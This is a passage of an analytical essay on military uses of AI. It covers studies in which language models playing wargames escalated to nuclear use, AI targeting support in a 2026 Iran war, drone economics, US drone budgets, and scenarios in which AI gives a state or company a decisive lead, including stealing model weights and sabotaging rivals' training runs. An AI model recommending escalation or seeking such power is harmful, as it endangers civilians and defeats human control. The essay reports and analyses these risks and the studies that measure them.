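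*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of graduate students in the United States. The exercises dealt with the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire, and the models received the same briefings and menus of actions as the students. Individual models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

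Each menu had between three and six options, so picking at random would match the students about 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models predicted the students' choices little or no better than chance. Part of the drop is an artefact, because the wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round. The students weren't experienced officials, so disagreeing with them isn't necessarily a mistake. But the low agreement is a problem for a planner who uses a model as a stand-in for a human opponent, because the model has to choose as a person would.

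### Nuclear war in 95% of games

The best-known experiments concern escalation. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each simulation had eight AI agents, each representing a country, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). The agents could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences.

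*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five models initially escalated by a statistically significant amount. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons, sometimes with little warning. These models are now several generations old, but the same paper cites similar results from 2025 with twelve newer ones.

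Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, simulated a more elaborate crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two rival nuclear powers for 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

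In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, for example against troops in the disputed territory. In 76%, a model threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which would devastate the other country. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In open-ended games it was so restrained that it lost all four matches against other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, usually by escalating sharply. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. He also acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

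The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a fairly uncommon action can appear in nearly every game when each game involves many choices. The games averaged almost 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If every choice carried an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, 96% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The real choices weren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

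The rules also favoured escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A leader who offered a concession while the opponent attacked would lose territory. The game had no parliament, ally or frightened public to make restraint worthwhile. The models may have made no concessions because conceding was a poor strategy under these rules.

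Accidents pushed in the same direction. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, never milder. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because an accident replaced a lesser step that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Payne reports this, yet he also cites GPT-5.2 as evidence that models other than Claude were willing to wage all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once.

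### The same model in three different games

Two later studies examined related questions without rerunning Payne's game. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of an invented board game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and it mentioned neither civilians nor morality.

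Five of the nine models launched in most or all runs whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less consistently. When its side was already winning comfortably, it launched in 40% of thirty runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the description of the game in English and changed only the language Claude was told to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese, even though the instruction has nothing to do with strategy. The reason may be that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims, but Touchent could not inspect the training data to find out.

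*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The team wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording, ran every version five times on each of eight models, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force.

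Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so comparing its results is the best way to see what they measure. In Touchent's game, it launched in 100% of runs in English. In Payne's, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, but rarely when there was no deadline. On the benchmark, it chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. These rates count different things, such as runs in one study and whole games in another, but that can't explain such a wide spread. A game's incentives and wording affect the result at least as much as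 the model does, so none of the three rates predicts what GPT-5.2 would advise in a real crisis.

The benchmark's most useful finding for military staff is that the models' answers are unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees a confident recommendation and can't tell that a second try might have produced the opposite. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so people may be inconsistent too. But a president will remember that an adviser changed his mind and can question him about it.

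### What a game can reveal about a real crisis

Panda and Reddie (2026), two researchers who run nuclear wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data about language models and very little about people. Military wargames exist largely to reveal how people reason under pressure. This is why the discussion afterwards matters so much, and without people that discussion can't happen.

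Models may escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials voice doubts in private, so those doubts seldom reach the training data. Nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical models on different texts, but it would explain why a model can write convincingly about resolve and much less convincingly about accepting a defeat.

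Payne is more hopeful. He thinks models could play thousands of crises that researchers could never stage with people, provided that researchers first calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning. That seems achievable for border incidents or disputes over fishing rights, since there are many real cases to compare. But no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so calibration is weakest for the crises in which simulation would be most valuable.

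Simulations are still useful for exposing a plan that fails even on favourable assumptions, or for showing which assumption matters most. Panda and Reddie propose using language models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, suggest enemy responses that a human team has overlooked, and sort through the notes afterwards. People can check all of this work. If an army intends to use a particular model as an adviser, it also makes sense to test it in games, because the army needs to know how that model behaves.

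Simulations of how a population would react to a new policy or a crackdown have the same calibration problem, though a government can at least compare simulated citizens with real ones.

### AI decision support in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest real test so far. It mainly tested finding and ranking targets, which is a narrower job than simulating a campaign. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance video and other intelligence. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude, even though the US government had announced a ban on Anthropic hours before the bombing began.

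The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites Washington Post and Guardian reports that the system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also reportedly recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

The evidence that this saved time is fairly good, though it comes mostly from the people in charge. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, collects the official statements in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI had helped cut some work from hours or days to seconds. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These totals don't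 separate the targets Maven proposed from those planners had listed before the war.

Speed improves some military decisions. The head of Air Force special operations said that intelligence about threats now reached aircrews in two or three seconds, down from twenty or thirty minutes. A pilot who hears about a missile battery half an hour late may already be dead. Speed doesn't help in the same way with choosing what to bomb, because making the choice in ten seconds instead of a day doesn't make a wrong target right.

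The course of the war doesn't suggest that the extra speed led to better strategy. Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under forty days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes Iran as still attacking American forces in late November and the Strait of Hormuz as effectively closed. According to officials who spoke to Axios, Cooper told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

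Maven found and ranked targets much faster, but the number of targets struck was a poor measure of progress toward the war's aim. A slow staff with paper maps could have made the same mistake, so the disappointing outcome gives more reason to distrust the measure than to distrust Maven's target lists.

The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing US officials attribute the error to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, so it is not established whether Maven contributed to the error. Even if it did, one disaster would not show that AI makes such errors more common. In 1988, with no AI involved, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian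 airliner and killed 290 people.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, with no evidence that the software reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that Maven caused it, since civilian harm also depends on how many strikes the military carries out and how strict its rules are. It is hard for outsiders to separate these causes because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified.

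Shabibi also describes an attack during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly judged it to be a target.

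Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing procedures. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said armies rarely ask for tools that help protect civilians, so they don't get them.

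Feldstein says that operators have very little time to review each target. A shortage of people probably isn't the main reason. In one eight-hour shift, 125 officers could review the first thousand targets for an hour each, and Maven had more than 20,000 military users in 2025. The US military seems to have used much of the time that AI saved to strike more targets instead of examining each one more carefully.

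## Which states and armed groups gain military power from these tools?

A small army can use drones in place of weapons it can't afford, and a rich one can add them to the weapons it already has. Who gains more depends on how far numbers can make up for quality, what it costs to stop a drone, and who can keep replacing losses.

### How far numbers can make up for quality

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked on the first of these questions during the First World War and published his answer in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose that every unit in army A can see and fire at every unit in army B, and vice versa. If one of A's units destroys *a* enemy units an hour, and one of B's destroys *b*, then

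dA/dt = −*b*B and dB/dt = −*a*A.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *a*A² − *b*B² stays constant throughout the battle. An army's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units times the square of their number, a result known as Lanchester's square law. The number is squared because a larger army both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

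An army of 1,000 units of quality 4 has a strength of 4 × 1,000², or four million. An army of 2,000 units of quality 1 has the same strength (1 × 2,000²), so the two would wipe each other out. An army with half as many units therefore needs units four times as good to match its opponent.

Small additions then matter a great deal. With 2,500 units instead of 2,000, the larger army would win and have √(2,500² − 4 × 1,000²) = 1,500 left. But if it sent its original 2,000 in two waves of 1,000, it would lose both waves, and the better army would still have about 700 units.

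The law also shows why a low price is attractive. An army that spends *M* on units costing *c* each gets *M*/*c* of them, so its strength is *qM*²/*c*², where *q* is quality. If a drone costs a tenth as much as a rival weapon, it can be a hundredth as good and the same budget will still buy equal strength. This helps a poor army against a rich one that keeps buying expensive weapons. But if both buy the same drones, an army with three times the budget has nine times the strength.

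The square law fails when units must fight one at a time, as on a narrow road, or when they fire blindly into an area. Strength is then closer to quality times number, so the 1,000 better units would beat the 2,000 and lose 500. The equations also leave out supply, surrender and reinforcements.

Another reason the law fits attack drones badly is that each one destroys itself when it hits. A better model is a salvo against a defence of limited capacity. If an airbase can shoot down 40 drones before it has to reload, an attack with 60 drones gets 20 through, while an attack with 30 gets none through. The number of drones still matters, but only above a threshold that the defender can raise.

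Data from real battles give the square law little support. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) compared several versions of Lanchester's equations with daily records from two large Second World War battles. No version fitted particularly well or consistently better than the others. The square law helps explain why planners want mass, but it is not a reliable way to predict a winner.

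### What it costs to stop a drone

An attacker gains more from large numbers of drones when they are expensive to shoot down. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, requests $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptor missiles, or about $4.3 million each. Most outside estimates put the cost of a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds, between $20,000 and $50,000. At $35,000 per drone, one interceptor costs as much as about 122 Shaheds.

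Firing can still make sense despite that ratio. If a drone has a 50% chance of wrecking a $100 million radar, the expected loss is $50 million, far more than the price of a $4.3 million missile. The defender's larger problem is running out of missiles. Russia launched 6,297 long-range drones in July 2025, according to a count by the news agency AFP based on Ukrainian air force figures. At that rate, firing one Patriot interceptor at each drone would use about 1,400 missiles a week.

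Munitions spending in the war with Iran caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" even for the United States, according to a Congressional Research Service finding cited by Mesa (2026) in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*. The shortfalls came from attacking as well as defending, so they don't show how much stopping drones alone depleted US stocks.

Cheaper defences can reverse the cost ratio. Ukrainian companies sell small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and hits half the time, the defender spends $6,000 on average to destroy a $35,000 Shahed. But the defender also needs radars to find the drone and crews close enough to intercept it at every site worth protecting, while the attacker can choose one site to strike. Small quadcopters near the front cost too little for interceptors to offer the same savings, so armies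 there rely more on jammers, nets and guns.

### Do drones favour the weak?

In its Spiderweb raid of 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small, inexpensive drones to attack some of Russia's most valuable aircraft. Ukraine's security service hid the drones in wooden cabins on lorries, which drove close to Russian airbases before the cabin roofs opened. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

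President Zelensky said that the raid used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. The security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft and $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten destroyed. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged only that several aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister said that the damaged ones would be repaired. Ukraine used about three drones per aircraft hit, going by its own count, or about twelve per aircraft destroyed, going by the American estimate.

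Even the lower figure is a very good return, since Russia no longer makes the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers that the drones struck. But the security service spent about eighteen months planning the attack, which depended on smuggling, reliable agents and surprise, all strengths of an experienced state intelligence service. An attacker also can't count on the same method working again once guards start searching lorries.

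Rebels have fewer of these advantages, but drones have helped them gain territory in Myanmar. After the army seized power in 2021, opposition fighters adapted commercial and agricultural drones to drop bombs. Three ethnic armed groups used such drones heavily in an offensive that began on 27 October 2023. Over the next year, the groups overran many army posts and captured Lashio, a city with a regional military headquarters.

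The army then caught up. It bought drones and jammers and expanded its own drone attacks, according to *The War from the Sky* (Su Mon, 2025), an analysis for the conflict monitor ACLED. The army also had aircraft, artillery and conscripts. China wanted trade along its border to resume and pressured the rebels, who handed Lashio back in April 2025. The army recovered other towns later that year.

Drones therefore gave the rebels a temporary advantage. They could buy the same machines as the army, but not as many or for as long, and a foreign government could restrict their supply. It is hard to say how much the drones contributed, because the 2023 offensive was also unusually well coordinated and struck an overstretched army.

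### Had drones changed war at all?

Before the full-scale war in Ukraine, some scholars doubted that drones had altered the balance between strong and weak. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones had not favoured attackers, narrowed the gap between major and minor powers, or made close combat unnecessary.

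One account describes air warfare as a competition between hiding and finding. An aircraft has to find its targets without letting air defences find it. Drones are slow, depend on radio links and can seldom defend themselves, so they need support from jamming, intelligence and other weapons to survive. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan's drones did so well partly because Armenia's air defences were old and poorly connected. On this account, the armies that gain power are those that can combine many skills, which they can't acquire just by buying drones.

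The first months of the war in Ukraine fitted this theory. Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones, the type made famous in Nagorno-Karabakh, struck Russian columns early in 2022 but did much less once Russia organised its air defences. The later years fitted it less well, because small attack drones fly too low for much of the air defence that stopped the TB2 and cost so little that losing most of them is acceptable. By September 2026 Ukraine attributed 71% of Russian casualties to drones, a share that would have been hard to predict from the three earlier wars.

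Calcara and colleagues underestimated how deadly cheap drones would become, but much of their argument still holds. Infantry still has to take and hold ground, and the Latvian intelligence assessment that drones make breakthroughs less likely is evidence against the idea that they favour attackers. The researchers were also right that an enemy with time and money could adapt. Russia, the richer side, copied Ukraine's methods and built drones in huge numbers.

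### Factories, chips and Chinese parts

In a long war, the side that replaces its drones fastest has a large advantage, which favours states with industry. Ukrainian officials put the country's capacity in 2025 at about four million drones a year. Ukraine could reach that capacity only because it had engineers, hundreds of small workshops and foreign money, which few rebel groups have.

Ukraine also depended on China. Even drones assembled in Kyiv use motors, motor magnets, batteries and cameras that come largely from Chinese factories. In May 2025 Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavic quadcopters to Ukraine while still supplying Russia. Beijing denied this. Whether or not his claim was true, a country that buys its parts from one supplier gives that supplier some influence over its war.

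American policy reflects the same worry. In December 2025 the US communications regulator stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, which protects American makers but cuts buyers off from the cheapest products. In its budget overview, the Department of War requested $48.7 billion for critical minerals, partly to rely less on foreign markets. That is almost as much as it sought for its main drone organisation, though the minerals go into far more than drones.

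Access to computer chips also separates rich states and armed groups from poor ones. A drone needs only a modest chip to follow a marked truck, and almost anyone can buy one. Training the most capable AI takes many thousands of advanced chips. Only a few companies design and make these, and most are made in Taiwan. Cheap drones are therefore likely to spread further than the best software for planning or for coordinating drones.

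Powerful states may still share these tools with allies. The Senate committee's defence policy bill for fiscal 2027, in the text published by Bill Sponsor, would let American aid to forces in the Indo-Pacific include testing and demonstrating uncrewed systems until the end of 2028. A small state with a rich ally can gain much more from drones than it could on its own budget.

### How much money the United States has approved

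The Pentagon's main funding request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), Replicator's successor. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The 2027 request is larger than the $52.8 billion request for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

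Congress has not approved the request. Only $1 billion of it was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by simple majority. Republicans had used the procedure a year earlier to approve roughly $150 billion for defence, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

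This time the plan stalled. The House adopted a budget resolution by two votes, but it set aside only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterm elections. On 14 October, Hegseth was still counting on about $50 billion for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, suggested in Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* that a version with around $100 billion might have better prospects. On 19 November, Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that Senate Republicans no longer expected to pass the package, and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

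The group would get far less from the regular spending bills. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that House appropriators approved $1 billion and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators proposed an additional $3 billion. Neither bill was law in early December, when Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the two chambers were still negotiating their overall spending totals.

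| Money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $225.9 million | Received |
| Fiscal 2027 request, regular budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Requested, apparently at a dead end |
| House appropriators' bill | $1 billion | Passed by committee, not law |
| Senate appropriators' bill | additional $3 billion | Proposed, not law |

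Even $1 billion would be more than four times the group's previous funding, so the build-up is real, though much smaller than the headline figure of $54.6 billion. Pentagon officials acknowledged that if the package failed, they might have to move some priorities into the regular budget or delay them until fiscal 2028. The Pentagon requested the $54.6 billion for research and development, so it can't be converted into a number of drones.

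The Drone Dominance Program is smaller and has firmer funding. The Pentagon announced it in 2025 and said about $1 billion would come from that year's reconciliation law. It plans four rounds of competition and purchases, starting with 30,000 small attack drones at about $5,000 each and ending with 150,000 at about $2,300. The last order is roughly what Ukraine could build in two weeks at its claimed 2025 capacity. The program's main value may be giving American factories steady orders and a reason to cut prices.

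ExecutiveGov puts the total fiscal 2027 request for drones and counter-drone defences at more than $74 billion, triple the previous year's spending. That includes the $54.6 billion for the warfare group, so it depends on the same stalled package.

### A drone command, with or without Congress

Hegseth wants to put these efforts under one Autonomous Warfare Command. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he says Ukraine shows the need for a system that can adapt, whichever type of drone it uses. The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could lead operations and also buy equipment much as the Army or Navy does.

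The 30 November memo that Vincent obtained directs officials to consult Congress on the new buying powers by the end of December and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. It adds that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

Section 161 of title 10 of the US Code lets the president establish combatant commands and requires him to notify Congress within 60 days. It doesn't support Vincent's claim that a new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. National Law Review interprets the statute the same way and cites Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019. The notification deadline doesn't apply during hostilities, which could matter if fighting with Iran continues.

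The Senate committee's defence policy bill would supply some of the budget and buying powers that may still require a new law. Section 917 would authorize a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields, branches within each service and power to run operational tests. A committee staffer said Ukraine's separate drone service partly inspired the proposal, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). The Senate version would give the command narrower buying powers than Hegseth wants, and the House has no equivalent provision. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubt that the final bill will include the Senate provision.

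The president can therefore probably create the command alone, but he needs Congress to give it a large budget. For now, the office that runs the project recommends how the services should spend their money, but the services keep most of it and sign most of the contracts. Delegated powers could change that balance without a vote, but would still depend on funds Congress had approved.

Outsiders will also shape what the Pentagon buys. Hegseth appointed Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founders of SpaceX and Anduril, to lead a study of future warfare with the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Their report on gaps in American capability is due on 28 January 2027. Musk and Luckey know the technology well, and their companies could profit from filling those gaps.

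### China has more factories and less experience

China publishes no drone budget comparable to the $54.6 billion request. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion), and most foreign analysts think its true military spending is higher. Differences between announced drone budgets would therefore mainly reflect how much each government publishes.

China has shown some of the uncrewed systems it is building. A parade on 3 September 2025 included jet-powered drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, and large uncrewed submarines. In December 2025 the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC announced the first flight of Jiu Tian, a large drone meant to release many smaller ones in the air. Neither event showed how well these machines work against jamming or how many China can deploy.

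China's civilian drone industry is better evidence of its strength. DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's consumer drones, and other Chinese companies make most of the parts. In a long war, China could switch some of its drone factories to military production, while its rivals would have to build or find replacements for the parts they import. China has also restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023, so it can slow another country's build-up without spending anything on its own.

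China's position in AI is less clear because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. Section 1248 of the Senate committee's bill, according to Bill Sponsor's text, would require a yearly report estimating how much computing power China has, how it gets American-designed chips (including through smuggling and remote access), and what military advantage those chips give it. The senators evidently think existing estimates aren't good enough.

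China's most obvious weakness is its lack of combat experience. Its army last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, whereas Ukrainian and Russian units test new drones against each other every week. Chinese engineers can study the war in Ukraine and sell parts to the people fighting it, but that doesn't train Chinese officers to coordinate drones, artillery and infantry under fire.

Geography also limits how China could use its numbers. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, far beyond the range of the small quadcopters that dominate in Ukraine. China would have to carry them across on ships or larger aircraft, while Taiwan could launch its own from the shore. Samuel Paparo, the American admiral responsible for the region, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion. But Taiwan would need large stocks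 of drones before a war began, because China could blockade the island and cut off new parts.

### How AI could produce a decisive lead

Drones have had mixed effects so far, and rivals have copied one another within months or a few years. Far more capable AI might change this. Some writers think it could make one state, or even one company, so strong militarily that no rival or coalition could resist it.

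The argument usually starts with automated research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. Three trends drive AI's growth. Computing power for the largest training runs rises about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Improvements after training add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these trends have the same effect as increasing computing power more than thirtyfold each year.

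The paper argues that if AI can eventually do what human researchers do, it could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. A small head start would then matter much more. If progress ran ten times faster than now, the weapons of a rival six months behind would lag by five years of progress at today's speed, and those of a rival two years behind would lag by twenty.

Research only produces designs, so the argument also depends on robots that can build weapons, factories and more robots. Suppose two rival countries each double their stock of such robots every year, and one starts a year earlier. The leader then has twice as many robots, and if its military force is also twice as large, Lanchester's square law gives it four times the strength. The rival could still match it with drones four times as good. If the stocks double every three months instead, a one-year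 start gives the leader sixteen times as many robots and 256 times the strength, which the rival could hardly offset with better drones.

Better planning could add to the advantage. A system with a detailed enough model of an enemy's forces might find a way to disable radars, communications and missile launchers at the same moment. But simulation is least reliable for wars that nobody has fought, and making the system more intelligent doesn't supply missing facts, such as where a submarine is or whether an officer will obey.

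Each step in this argument depends on the one before it. Rapid research produces only designs unless there are robot factories to build them. Without rapid research, the factories still produce large numbers of ordinary drones, which could be enough to defeat a smaller country.

### What could stop the leader

Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle for a state with a decisive lead, because it would have to prevent its rival from destroying its cities in return. If the rival had 200 warheads that could reach the leader, and the leader had a 99% chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of stopping all 200, and on average two would get through. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each.

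This calculation wrongly treats the warheads as independent. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable most of them at once, while one undetected submarine could carry dozens. The leader also couldn't rehearse the attack against the real target, and would have to trust its estimates with millions of lives at stake.

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) warned that AI might help one side track the other's mobile missile launchers. A state that merely feared this might disperse its weapons or prepare to fire them sooner. AI can also help hide launchers. In RAND's *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*, Burdette and colleagues (2025) consider how armies could use AI to deceive an enemy's sensors, for example with decoys and false signals. Nobody can yet tell whether AI will help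 more with hiding weapons or with finding them.

Even if nuclear weapons survive, they don't deter every kind of aggression. A leader could take many small steps, such as blockading an ally or disabling a satellite, none of which seems worth a nuclear war. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest would depend on an ally's promise to use its own.

Production delays would give rivals time to respond. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had only about nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. That was too few to turn its lead into control over everyone else. The government may also have lacked the will, as it chose not to start a war to preserve its monopoly.

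Robot factories would still need mines, electricity and machine tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that research would speed up least where experiments are slow or expensive, and most in fields like mathematics that can advance through reasoning or simulation. It compares the likely effect on human decisions to living through a century of normal progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. So little time for decisions would hamper the leader's own army, which has to test weapons and train people to use them, but it would also leave rivals little time to notice that they were falling behind.

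Spies could shorten the lead, because a trained AI system is a set of numbers in a file, and a thief who copies the file has most of what the developer paid for. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal such files and concludes that defending against the most capable states would take years of work and help from government. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If progress were ten times faster, taking four years to catch up would be far too slow. A thief would also need enough computing power to run many copies of the stolen system, and export limits on chips could prevent them from getting it.

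Rivals can often copy an invention without stealing it, and the inventor may not use it best. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre and Predd (2025) take seriously the possibility that AI could suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". They also note that an army's ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than who invented it. Ukraine has used quadcopters effectively without having invented them, while the Pentagon's trouble with Replicator shows that even a rich inventor can adopt its own technology badly. This history is less reassuring if AI removes the slow human steps that made adoption difficult.

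The last obstacle is sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would allow a rival to dominate it. They expect states to deter one another through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state's bid for dominance provokes attacks on its AI project. A rival might begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally fire missiles at data centres. When the paper was published, Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Schmidt, a former head of Google, has invested in military drones.

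Data centres are large, fixed targets, and rivals have a strong motive to attack them if they otherwise expect to be defeated. But the threat of attack deters only if rivals can tell when a project is about to become dangerous. A country whose progress comes from better algorithms might show few outward signs of it, and a government that fears strikes can bury its computers or spread them over many sites. RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to strike first on uncertain evidence. If the victim has nuclear weapons, a strike meant to prevent a decisive lead could start a war that neither side wants.

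A decisive lead over every nuclear power requires several unproven things at once: very rapid research, factories that multiply quickly, a reliable way to neutralise nuclear weapons, and rivals who neither steal the technology nor attack in time. A few years' advantage in drones and the factories to replace them might be enough for a decisive lead over a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, and a great power could gain that advantage well before AI surpasses human researchers.

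A company would find it harder than a state to gain military power. Even with the best AI, it would have no army, and its data centres would be on land where a government controls the police, the power grid and the courts. It would have to acquire weapons without alarming officials, or persuade them to help. A company that already makes drones, satellites or military software would be closer to having military power than one that only trains language models. Such a company would probably gain that power most easily through the government that buys its products.

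## Would rulers who command machines still need the consent of soldiers?

A government that defeats its neighbours with drones may still need soldiers to control its own capital. Rulers have depended on many people to fight foreign wars, and on far fewer to obey orders when citizens or rival politicians resist at home. Drones could reduce both kinds of dependence, but the historical evidence for each is quite different.

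### Rights in exchange for soldiers

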